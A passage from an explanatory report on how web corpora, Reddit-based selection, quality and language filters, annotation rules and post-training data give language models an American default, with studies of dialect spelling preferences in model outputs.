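Authors may benefit from not naming the country. In the study by Kahalon and colleagues, articles on samples from outside the United States tended to have fewer citations if the title named the country, but articles on American samples did not. The result for non-WEIRD countries is based on 19 articles with the country in the title, and a title that names a country may also signal a narrower topic, so this is weak evidence that the name itself discouraged readers.

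The team therefore ran experiments with 188 students in the United States and 274 in Germany. When students rated the relevance of a single title, their ratings did not differ significantly by which country the title named, or whether it named one. When they picked two articles from a list of eight, the Americans favoured titles that mentioned the United States. The Germans, who had no titles about Germany to choose from, favoured titles that named no country. The German result fits the idea that readers prefer findings that sound general, but the Americans' choices look more like interest in their own country.

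Kahalon and colleagues recommend naming the country in the abstract but not in the title. This would avoid any penalty for naming it in the title, and readers could still find out who took part. The United States would remain the default unless authors who study Americans also named their country in the abstract.

Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language, often leave English unnamed in a similar way. The linguist Emily Bender urged them to name the language they study even when it is English, advice that became known as the Bender rule. Many still don't follow it. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) reports that English was the second most common language name in the titles of the field's papers, although far more work dealt with English than with any other language. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance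 across the World's Languages* (2021) finds that a substantial share of papers never clearly identify the language they study, which is usually English.

The omission also distorts measurements of the problem. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) counts languages by searching papers for their names, and acknowledges that it probably underestimates how much research is on English. Castro Torres's country counts have the same weakness.

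A paper can follow the Bender rule by naming the language it studies and still leave the country unstated. "English" could mean the English of Lagos, Mumbai or Ohio. The labelling rules in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), a study of bias in peer review, require Indian, Australian and Scots English to be recorded as "English". That makes sense for a study that compares languages, but anyone who reused the labels could not tell from them whether a paper was about Indian English.

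### Who writes the labelling rules and who applies them

The people who label data may have little say in what the labels mean. Annotators in Kenya, the Philippines and India do much of the labelling for AI companies, often under rules written in the United States. A dataset labelled this way would look African or Asian if it were classified only by its annotators' countries.

Suppose an annotator in Nairobi is choosing the better of two answers to a question about how much notice to give before quitting a job. One answer is that two weeks is customary, which is true in the United States, and the other is that it depends on the contract and local law. The annotator may well prefer the second, but might choose the first if the instructions are to prefer direct answers and all the worked examples are American. An annotator whose pay depends on agreeing with the client's answers has even more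 reason to guess what an American would choose.

Looser rules give annotators more influence. If the instructions only ask which answer is more helpful, annotators have to rely on their own experience to decide. This matters especially for the preference data that developers use in post-training, because a choice between two answers often can't be checked against a fact. To separate the influence of the rules from that of the annotators, researchers could give the same rules to annotators in two countries, and then give the same annotators two sets of rules. If the labels changed only in the second case, recruiting annotators from more countries would do little to remove an American default.

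The ICWSM count shows how many places can influence a single set of labels. Septiandri and colleagues paid 188 people, who had to live in the United Kingdom, the United States, Ireland, Australia, Canada or New Zealand, to extract details such as the users' country from the papers. The researchers who wrote the workers' instructions worked in Britain and came from Southeast Asia and Southern Europe. They decided which countries were Western using a classification by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, but counted every member of the European Union as Western. Turkey, Japan and Chile are non-Western under this scheme.

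The study of over-reliance on Western participants recruited its own workers from six Western countries. This probably did no harm, because the task was to find facts in English-language papers, and the correct answers didn't depend on where the worker lived. The workers' accuracy was a bigger problem. Only 38.2% of them extracted everything correctly, and two authors had to review and correct the entries for 216 papers. Correcting answers about whether a joke is offensive would not be so simple.

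### Old samples in new benchmarks

The participants in a study can influence AI research long after the study is over. Social scientists have begun to use language models as simulated participants in experiments, and they need a way to check whether the simulations behave like people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for this. It reconstructs published experiments, gives the simulated participants the original instructions, runs the original statistical tests on their answers and judges the results against those of the original human participants. The first 12 studies on the platform date from 1946 to 2007, and all used WEIRD samples.

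One of the platform's two scores measures whether humans and simulated participants lead to the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. In its simplest form, the score is:

$$A = \pi_h\pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the probability that the effect exists among humans, given the original data, and $\pi_a$ is the same probability for the simulated participants. The first term is the chance that the effect exists in both groups, and the second is the chance that it exists in neither.

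An effect could be strong among American students but absent in rural Bolivia. If the original American data gives $\pi_h$ = 0.99 and an accurate simulation of rural Bolivians gives $\pi_a$ = 0.10, the score is 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90, or about 0.11. A simulation that wrongly made the Bolivians behave like American students, with $\pi_a$ = 0.99, would score 0.98.

This example is invented, but the risk is plausible. Four of the 12 studies are about strategic interaction, and Henrich and colleagues found some of the clearest differences between societies in economic games. The choice of sample wouldn't matter for effects that are the same everywhere.

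So far, the models do not imitate even the WEIRD participants well. They averaged 0.397 out of 1 on this measure, and the best scored 0.53. When Liu and colleagues gave the simulated participants ages, genders and occupations drawn from the original samples, nine of the ten models did better, but the overall improvement was only just statistically significant.

Starting with classic experiments made sense because a benchmark needs reliable answers, and other researchers had independently replicated these effects. Liu and colleagues warn users to be careful when testing simulations of non-WEIRD or present-day groups, and they expect contributors to add more recent cross-cultural studies. Researchers could then compare simulated Bolivians with real ones, if the platform reported results for each population separately. If it averaged the new results with those from the 12 original studies, an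 accurate simulation of Bolivians could still lose points for not behaving like the WEIRD participants.

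## Reddit as training text and as a judge of quality

Reddit users helped choose the training text of some influential language models without being hired or asked to, unlike annotators, who know that they are labelling data. Reddit is an American discussion site made up of forums, called subreddits, where people post links or their own writing and vote each other's posts up or down. AI developers have used the votes to select web pages, and they and other researchers have used the posts themselves as text and as data. For example, a user's vote for a BBC article about Kenya affects which pages a model is trained on, and a user's complaint about a waiter may affect what it learns about tipping.

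### Choosing pages by vote

In 2019 OpenAI wanted a large collection of readable web pages to train GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Held in *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture on training text, the company collected pages that Reddit posts linked to and kept those with at least three upvotes. It then extracted the text and removed boilerplate such as menus. The result, WebText, contained the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them.

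WebText's threshold of three upvotes was low, since Reddit automatically counts one vote from the person who posts, so two other people could be enough. The harder requirement was that somebody had to post the link. A guide to Nigeria's university entrance exam might be accurate, well written and popular in Lagos, but it would not get into WebText if nobody shared it on Reddit.

OpenAI did not release WebText, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open replica called OpenWebText. Just 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, at 1.5% each, followed by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Five of the ten largest domains were American, together supplying 4.8% of the documents, and three were British, supplying 3.8%. The collection chosen by Reddit's voters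 therefore seems Anglo-American rather than purely American, although British news sites also carry plenty of American news.

Many of the links came from the busiest subreddits, such as r/politics, r/news and r/worldnews. These names are a good example of an unmarked default, since r/politics is for American politics while British politics has r/ukpolitics. American domestic politics is off-topic in r/worldnews, so an article about an election in India belongs there but one about a Senate race in Ohio does not.

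OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on these pages. Its 2020 paper on the model reports that an enlarged version of WebText supplied about 4% of the available text but 22% of the training mix, because OpenAI sampled more often from the collections it considered better.

### Turning the votes into a quality score

Reddit's links could not supply enough text for GPT-3. Held puts GPT-2's training set at about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-3's at about 400 billion. Most of the additional text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that includes a great deal of spam, pornography and repeated boilerplate. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to pick out the better pages. It published a description but not the classifier itself, and Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it as closely as they could:

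1. They took 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3, a large collection of copyrighted ebooks, as examples of high-quality text.
2. They took 240 million words from a random sample of Common Crawl as examples of low-quality text.
3. They converted each document into counts of words and short phrases, and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a weight for each. Words that were more typical of the first group tended to get positive weights.
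4. They ran the classifier on new documents, adding up the weights and converting the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The formula for the last step is:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times word or phrase $i$ appears, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. In an invented example where $b$ is 0, "told reporters" might have a weight of 1.5 and "click here" a weight of −2. A page that contains only the first phrase, used once, would score 0.82, and one that contains only the second, also used once, would score 0.12.

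The developers labeled documents from the three chosen collections as good and those from Common Crawl as bad, without anyone rating their quality. Held explains that the developers were looking for the Common Crawl pages that the classifier mistook for documents from the better group. The rebuilt classifier sorted 91.7% of its test text correctly, which only means that it could usually tell the two sources apart.

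OpenAI did not simply keep every page above a certain score. Its paper on GPT-3 gives a rule with a random element, which amounts to keeping a page with this probability:

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2-s)^{-9}$$

A page that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance of being kept, compared with 2.6% for a page that scores 0.5 and 0.3% for one that scores 0.1. Some unusual pages will get through, but most will be removed.

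GPT-3's quality classifier had three sources of high-quality examples. One was GPT-2's corpus of pages chosen by Reddit voters, which supplied a third of those examples in the rebuilt version. Held's lecture mentions only this source. The other two have similar leanings. Gururangan and colleagues report that the most common authors in Books3 are American and British, and that seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are American presidents. Removing the Reddit pages might have changed the classifier less than its critics expect.

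### Which school newspapers passed

Gururangan and colleagues examined whose writing the filter selected by scoring 910,000 articles, published between 2010 and 2019, from the newspaper websites of 1,410 American high schools. These newspapers provided many texts of the same kind by people in different circumstances, and the team could match each school's location with census data on wealth, education and urbanisation.

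Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher on average. The team used the 968 schools with suitable data to estimate each factor's effect while holding the others constant, and found that each effect was small. For example, doubling the typical home value in the area raised the average score by one percentage point.

The effects are larger in combination. Consider two public schools with 16 students per teacher. One has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. The other has 250 students and is in a fully rural county, in an area where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. The team's estimates imply average scores of roughly 0.36 for the first school and 0.22 for the second. Under OpenAI's rule, an article with the first score has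 about a 1.2% chance of getting into the corpus, compared with about 0.6% for one with the second. However, such factors accounted for only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

A student's topic mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher, after adjustment for length and the use of pronouns. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and each doubling of its length raised it by 9. Long articles about the election in the style of a newspaper resembled the texts that the filter was trained on.

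These preferences are harder to accept because the scores did not match other signs of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Across 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language, the correlation between the scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The essay question made a much bigger difference. Essays about whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored far lower than essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

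These results do not show that the filter favoured American writing over writing from elsewhere. All the newspapers were American, so the study measures selection by place and wealth within one country. The filter gave high scores to articles about Trump, but it might have scored articles about Narendra Modi just as highly, so those scores do not establish an American default. The TOEFL essays came from learners of English, but the team compared them by mark and by question rather than by country. The team acknowledges that its use of English text from the United States perpetuates some of the biases it identifies.

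A better test of the country effect would compare school newspapers in Ohio, Lagos and Mumbai, matched for subject, length and the wealth of the school. Researchers could then retrain the classifier without the Reddit-linked pages and score the same articles again. If the gap between Ohio and Lagos shrank, that would be evidence that Reddit's voters in particular contributed to it, and not just the collections as a whole.

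### Are most Reddit users American?

Critics often trace Reddit's influence on AI to its American users, so their number matters. The table gives average weekly visitors in millions. The figures up to 2025 come from Stock Analysis' *Reddit Weekly Active Unique Users by Geography* (2026). Those for 2026 combine the worldwide total of 493.1 million in Reddit's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) with the rounded American figure in Reddit's *Q1 26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

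| Quarter | United States | Elsewhere | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 91.7 | 116.9 | 44% |
| January–March 2024 | 151.3 | 154.9 | 49% |
| October–December 2024 | 172.2 | 207.2 | 45% |
| October–December 2025 | 193.4 | 278.2 | 41% |
| January–March 2026 | about 200 | about 293 | 41% |

Americans made up nearly half of Reddit's weekly users in early 2024, but they were not a majority in any quarter from mid-2022 onwards. They are still heavily over-represented, since the United States has about 4% of the world's people and roughly ten times that share of Reddit's users. The figures start too late to show who voted for the pages in WebText, which OpenAI had assembled by 2019.

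Americans account for a slightly larger share of Reddit's visits than of its users. In the third quarter of 2025, Reddit had 51.6 million daily users in the United States and 64.4 million elsewhere, according to BestMediaInfo's *Reddit Q3 ad revenue rises 74% to $549 million*. Americans were thus 44% of daily users, compared with 42% of weekly users in the same quarter. About 27% of American weekly users visited on an average day, as did about 25% of the others.

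Neither measure shows who wrote the text. Reddit's user counts include people who only read, but users have to log in to post, comment or vote. In the year to early 2026, logged-in users grew by 7% and logged-out users by 26%. Daily users also grew by 7% in the United States and by 26% abroad. The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with much of the foreign growth coming from people who only read.

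Machine translation is another reason for caution in inferring where Reddit's writers live from where its visitors live. Reddit's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) describes translation into 30 languages as a major driver of growth outside the United States. Someone in São Paulo who reads an American's advice in Portuguese counts as a Brazilian user, but an American wrote the advice. Reddit has also been promoting local content in India, Brazil, Germany and other countries, which could bring in more foreign writers. A count of posts by the author's country would settle how much of the text is American.

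The number of visitors to Reddit can change without any change in who writes there. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports an average of 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026. But fewer people were arriving from search engines, and the company warned that its daily audience could shrink by more than a tenth in the next quarter. If most of the lost readers live abroad, Reddit will look more American even if the same people keep posting. Revenue is an even poorer guide to who writes on Reddit, because the United States' 80% share depends partly on what advertisers will pay to reach Americans.

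Figures on age and sex are older. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative. Pew surveyed adults in the United States, but the paper attributes the figures to "Reddit users", so even a careful study of bias treats American users as the default. The survey is closer in time to WebText than the company's figures are, so it may describe reasonably well the Americans whose Reddit votes helped select WebText's pages. It is no guide to users in India or to Reddit's much larger audience today.

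### Posts as text and as research data

Developers can also train models directly on what Reddit users write. The clearest documentation comes from open corpora, whose contents are public. Reddit posts and comments make up about 3% of Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI released for research. The comments contain a lot of informal talk about everyday life, which is scarce in news and encyclopedias, so a discussion of how much to tip could influence a model's assumptions about restaurants more than its length would suggest.

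Google and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 for access to Reddit's content. Reddit earned $48 million from sources other than advertising in the third quarter of 2026, 35% more than a year earlier. This category includes data licences, but the total does not show what any one customer paid or how it used the text. On its earnings call in early 2026, Reddit told investors that AI companies' models rely on its conversations "to train and power their products". Reddit has an interest in making its data sound indispensable, and the phrase covers both training and later retrieval. A chatbot can look up a Reddit thread to answer a question even if the thread had no part in its training.

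Researchers have also used Reddit to study morality. On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers give a verdict. The Scruples dataset contains 32,000 of these anecdotes with the readers' verdicts, which makes it convenient for training or testing a model's moral judgements. But the verdict on an adult who refuses to pay rent to their parents, or skips a cousin's wedding, could easily depend on where the reader lives, so a model that predicts the majority verdict has learned the views of this particular group of readers. Researchers cannot simply separate American verdicts from Indian ones, because Reddit does not show each voter's country.

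Other researchers have tried to use Reddit to make models less American. CultureBank collects descriptions of customs around the world, about 11,000 from Reddit and 12,000 from TikTok. It could well have helped ChatGPT with the Spanish restaurant. But its coverage may depend on what people find worth mentioning. An American in Madrid might post that nobody tips, while a Spaniard would have little reason to bring it up. Posts by travellers and emigrants are useful for this reason, but they may describe a country mainly by how it differs from the writer's home.

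Subreddit names can also mislead researchers who want data from particular regions. *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea, 2025) compares gender associations across regions using 500 top posts each from r/asia, r/africa, r/europe, r/northamerica and r/oceania. The paper acknowledges that it did not control for who wrote the posts. A top post on r/africa could come from a student in Nairobi, a Nigerian family in Houston or an American tourist, and the people who upvoted it could live anywhere.

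The same paper also analysed web pages from different regions, identified by country domains such as ".in" for India. One test measured how strongly the text associated men with careers and women with family. The score was 1.89 for North America and 1.51 for Asia, but −0.57 for South America, where the association was reversed. If gender associations differ this much between regions, posts by Americans on r/africa could give a misleading picture of African attitudes.

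### What carries over to current models

OpenAI documented in its GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers that it used Reddit to select training text. The leading developers no longer publish full details of their training data, so outsiders cannot check what share of the text used to train Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini came from Reddit, or whether Reddit votes helped select the rest.

Developers still use classifiers to filter web pages. Held, who worked on the training data for Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4, lists both models as examples, along with several open datasets. But a classifier doesn't have to use Reddit as its standard. FineWeb-Edu, for example, used a language model to grade pages for their educational value. The classifier for DCLM, an open dataset from 2024, was trained partly on popular answers from Reddit's r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. Unlike GPT-2's standard, this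 one favors pages that resemble Reddit users' own writing rather than the news articles they shared.

Reddit may also influence models indirectly, through text that older models wrote. Held's lecture mentions Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers that researchers generated with text-davinci-003, a later relative of GPT-3. If that model had picked up American assumptions from pages chosen by Reddit voters, it could have passed them on to models trained on Alpaca. Each step is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the data behind text-davinci-003, and the same assumptions could have come from Wikipedia, books or the rest of the web.

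Models might treat the United States as the default country even without Reddit's influence, because the web already contained a great deal of American text before Reddit users voted on any of it. This alternative explanation applies to every claim that Reddit made models American. Researchers could test it by training two small models on equal amounts of text from the same crawl, one on text selected with Reddit's help and the other on text selected without it, and asking both about tips, taxes and dinner times without naming a country. If both gave American answers equally often, Reddit's votes would be an unlikely cause.

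## What web corpora contain and what filtering removes

A guide to Nigeria's university entrance exam that nobody shared on Reddit could still reach a language model through Common Crawl, which supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix. But filtering would very likely remove it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text and ended up with 570 gigabytes, just over 1%.

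A web page enters an English training corpus only if a crawler finds it, a program recognises it as English, filters accept it, and deduplication doesn't remove it as a copy. Pages from some countries fail these steps more often than pages from others.

### Collecting the pages

A crawler is a program that visits websites, saves their pages and follows the links on them, so it can easily miss a page that few other sites link to. Common Crawl's crawler also requests English content, so a site that offers the same article in Hindi and English may supply only the English version. To widen its coverage, Common Crawl launched a project in December 2024 that invites speakers of other languages to submit web addresses, and its crawler now starts from extra addresses in 130 less-represented languages.

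Common Crawl considers top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, a significant sign of whether a crawl favours certain countries. The table gives Common Crawl's figures for the percentage of pages in some of the main groups.

| Domains | 2015 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| .edu, .gov and .mil | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| European | 4.7 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| Asian | 0.8 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
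| South American | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| African | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

American universities, government bodies and armed forces own nearly all the sites in the second row, and these sites' share of pages has fallen by about three quarters since 2015. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but still only 0.6% of pages. The total American share is hard to estimate from domains, because most American sites use .com, as do many sites elsewhere. North American country domains account for 1.6% of pages, about half of South America's share, but this doesn't mean that South America supplies more of the web.

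Estimates of how much of the web is in English range from a fifth to a half. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* gives 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, a research observatory on languages online, gives 20% of web pages, with Chinese at 19%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from sites in several languages. If a company publishes its site in seven languages, a survey may count it as one English website, although six sevenths of its pages are in other languages. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) argues that earlier methods strongly favoured English because they neglected such sites. A crawler that requests pages in English could create a similar bias.

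Many other languages barely appear in Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an analysis of Common Crawl's statistics, counts 122 languages that each had less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers but only 0.0127% of the pages. These figures need some caution because software identified each page's language and compiled the analysis.

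Developers have often increased the imbalance. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, report that English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training data and 90% of Llama 2's. Both figures are far above even the higher estimate for the web.

### Deciding what counts as English

Google researchers built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, keeping only pages that a language-identification program rated as having at least a 0.99 probability of being in English. If a Nigerian guide contains many Yoruba names and the program gives it a probability of 0.97, the filter removes it, even though any English speaker could read it.

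In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) investigated whose pages such programs reject. They collected self-descriptions from 10.3 million websites, took one other page from each site, and used the places named in the self-descriptions to link 63% of the sites to a country. When they checked 200 self-descriptions by hand, the country a site named most often was correct for 79% of the sites that named any country.

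The team then ran ten filters on the sampled pages. Four were language-identification programs, five scored pages for quality by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia, and one was a set of rules on features such as length and repetition. For most of the scoring programs, the team examined the effect of removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages.

Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The language-identification program CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. It removed only 5.2% of pages overall, so it probably kept most pages from Eastern Asia.

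Subject matter explains part of the gap. About 29% of the East Asian sites fell into a group dominated by products and equipment, and the programs tend to give low scores to lists of product names and specifications. Asia still had the lowest English scores of any continent after the team adjusted for topic. The programs sometimes misclassified English as another language when it contained unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Other pages did mix languages, for example by putting a Chinese translation beside the English text. Developers usually accept or reject a whole page, so rejecting a mixed page also removes its English paragraphs.

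The actual losses are probably larger, because the study included only pages that another program had already rated as more likely to be English than not. Better tests of these programs are becoming available, such as Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), which covers web text in 109 languages. But a program could do well on CommonLID and still reject English from Lagos, unless the test's English examples include pages like the exam guide.

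### Filtering for quality and removing copies

The study used filtering rules from Gopher, a language model by Google DeepMind. These rules remove pages that are too short or repetitive, or that lack common English words such as "the" and "with". They removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern America and Northern Europe.

Topic generally affected the quality classifiers' scores more than location did. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter put 33% of home inspectors' pages in its lowest-scoring tenth and preferred pages by news correspondents and game developers. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its scores, so these filters do not simply favour rich countries.

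Small differences can add up when developers use several filters. Suppose three filters each keep 90% of pages from one country and 80% from another, and their decisions are independent. After all three, 73% of the first country's pages remain, but only 51% of the second's. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so their results do not show how large the combined effect is in practice.

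Rules designed for English can also fail in other languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) points out that average word counts differ between languages, so a fixed threshold that removes junk in one language may remove good pages in another. FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus, uses thresholds adjusted for more than 1,000 languages, but adjusting them takes a great deal of computing.

C4 also excludes every page that contained a word from a list originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. This filter removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word. Only 31% of the discarded pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled belonged to largely sexual topics. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

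This filter also affected groups within the United States very differently, so a mostly American corpus can still leave out many Americans. It removed 42% of pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

The method behind these figures also has an American default. Its classifier, trained on tweets and American census categories, placed every page in one of four groups: African American, Hispanic, White or "other". The Nigerian exam guide would have to go in one of these groups, so the method cannot measure how much Nigerian English the filter removed.

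Developers also remove duplicates. If a Ghanaian newspaper and the *Washington Post* print the same agency report, a corpus may keep only the *Post*'s copy. This loses little unless the Ghanaian editors added local details. Deduplication could also reduce the American share, since a widely copied American article would count once instead of a hundred times. Lucy and colleagues mention deduplication but do not test it, so their study does not show which effect is larger.

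### What was left in C4

Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen C4 pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. Because these percentages are relative to the US count, each country's share of the whole corpus is about half as large, or about 1.7% for India. Nigeria had roughly 27 pages in the sample, compared with about 90,000 for the United States.

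Server location is a weak guide to who wrote a page. A newspaper in Lagos may rent space in an American data centre, and many large sites keep copies around the world, so a crawler in the United States would probably receive the American copy. C4's largest source of text was Google's patent website, which includes thousands of Japanese and Chinese patents that Google machine-translated into English. The location of Google's server does not show where the inventors lived.

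The self-descriptions in *AboutMe* are a better guide than server locations, although they come from later crawls. Most of the sites with a known country were American or British, but India came third, ahead of Canada and Australia. This suggests that server locations understate how much English text comes from India. Nigeria was not among the top ten countries, despite having over 100 million English speakers.

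### American and British words in training data

Nayeem and Rafiei looked for the American lean in the words themselves. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, of which 1,538 differ in spelling ("color" and "colour") and 275 are different words ("elevator" and "lift"). For each pair they calculated the American share:

$$P_{AmE} = \frac{f_{AmE}}{f_{AmE}+f_{BrE}}$$

Here $f_{AmE}$ and $f_{BrE}$ are the counts of the American and British forms. If a corpus contains "color" 600 times and "colour" 200 times, the American share is 600/800, or 75%. Suppose it also contains "traveler" 95 times and "traveller" 5 times, a share of 95%. The average of the two shares is 85%, but the American share of all 900 occurrences is only 77%, because "color" and "colour" account for 800 of them.

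The researchers applied this to six pretraining corpora. They also used a broader method, DIALIGN, to classify 10,000 documents from each corpus as American or British. The table gives the American percentages.

| Corpus | Spelling | Vocabulary | Documents classed as American |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 86.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Wikipedia | 72.9 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| C4 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 77.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
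| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |

DIALIGN breaks a text into runs of two to five words and looks up how often each run appears in American and British books. If a run is four times as common in American books, the method multiplies the base-2 logarithm of that ratio (2) by the difference between the frequencies divided by their sum (3/5). This adds 1.2 points to the American side, or 1.8 if the run contains a word from the list of pairs. The method labels the text American or British according to which side has more points. On 1,500 short news passages, it distinguished HuffPost's American news from the BBC's English news with 93% accuracy.

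The researchers also counted the listed words in 21 public datasets for post-training. They found 28.9 million occurrences, of which 76.17% were American. Most occurrences in every dataset were American, from 65.3% in Databricks Dolly to 89.7% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct. Three related collections of tasks (OpenOrca, FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions) supplied about 60% of the occurrences, so the overall percentage depends heavily on them.

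The share was 86.86% for safety-preference data, in which annotators or software choose the safer of two answers. But this category contains only one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which comes from Peking University. Employees of an American company wrote Dolly, the least American of the 21 datasets.

How American a dataset is may depend more on who or what wrote the text than on where the dataset's makers worked. Language models wrote much of the text in WizardLM, Alpaca and UltraChat, which are 84 to 90% American, while Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit posts and comments, is 72% American. OpenAssistant and OpenOrca are exceptions. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant, which is 83% American, and models wrote the answers in OpenOrca, which is 72% American. If models favour American forms more strongly than people do, developers who train new models on their output will strengthen that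 preference.

### From training data to answers

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei tested nine tokenizers on the listed words. GPT-4's averaged 2.73 tokens for the American spellings and 2.86 for the British ones, a gap of 4.8%. Eight of the nine used more tokens for British spellings, while the tokenizer of Velvet, an Italian model, showed no significant difference. The gaps were larger, at 13 to 19%, for pairs of different words.

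The spelling gap is weak evidence of bias. British spellings are often longer, as in "colour", "traveller" and "catalogue", so even a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of British and American text might need more tokens for them. The gap also affects British users very little, because most words are spelled the same in both varieties.

The study also found that developers reuse tokenizers. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer split every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's did. A British developer can therefore inherit an American component without choosing American English.

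The researchers next tested which forms the models expect. They took five model families, each with a base model and a post-trained version, and used pairs of sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". They kept only pairs with the same number of tokens, and calculated each sentence's loss:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. A higher loss means the model assigns the sentence a lower probability per token. All ten models had a higher average loss on the British sentences, by 0.19 to 0.42 per token.

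In a six-token sentence, a gap of 0.2 per token adds up to 1.2, which makes the American version $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as likely as the British one. This is close to the three-to-one ratio in the pretraining corpora, so base models may simply have learned how common each form is. A gap of 0.4 makes the American version about 11 times as likely.

The gap was larger after post-training in all five model families. It rose from 0.21 to 0.40 for StableLM 2, but only from 0.21 to 0.23 for Ministral. This fits the American lean of the post-training datasets, though Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they would need controlled experiments to establish the cause. Every sentence pair favoured the American spelling in every model, which is surprising because Americans themselves often write "dialogue" and "catalogue". The test may have excluded pairs with such words because their token counts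 differed.

A model that always picks the most likely word will write "color" every time, even if a quarter of its training examples had "colour". Over-representation in the data can therefore become a default in the model's answers without anyone choosing it.

The researchers asked ten models 300 questions from Google searches and 300 from Reddit's r/explainlikeimfive. They removed questions that contained any of the listed words, set the models to pick the most likely token each time, and asked for 50-word answers, once in "English" and once in "British English". The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of answers that DIALIGN classed as American.

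| Model | Google questions, English | Google questions, British English | Reddit questions, English | Reddit questions, British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 45.3 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 47.3 | 69.0 | 30.0 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 |

All ten models, including those from China, France, Italy, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, gave mostly American answers when asked for "English". Asking for British English made a large difference for the bigger models and very little for StableLM 2. That model also wrote 74 to 97 words on average when asked for exactly 50, so it may just be bad at following instructions. None of these models is current, and newer ones may respond better.

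The remaining 30 to 50% is harder to interpret for the bigger models because Nayeem and Rafiei did not have British people answer the same questions. A British person explaining the rules of American football in 50 words might use no distinctively British word, and DIALIGN could easily class the answer as American.

### Is half the right baseline?

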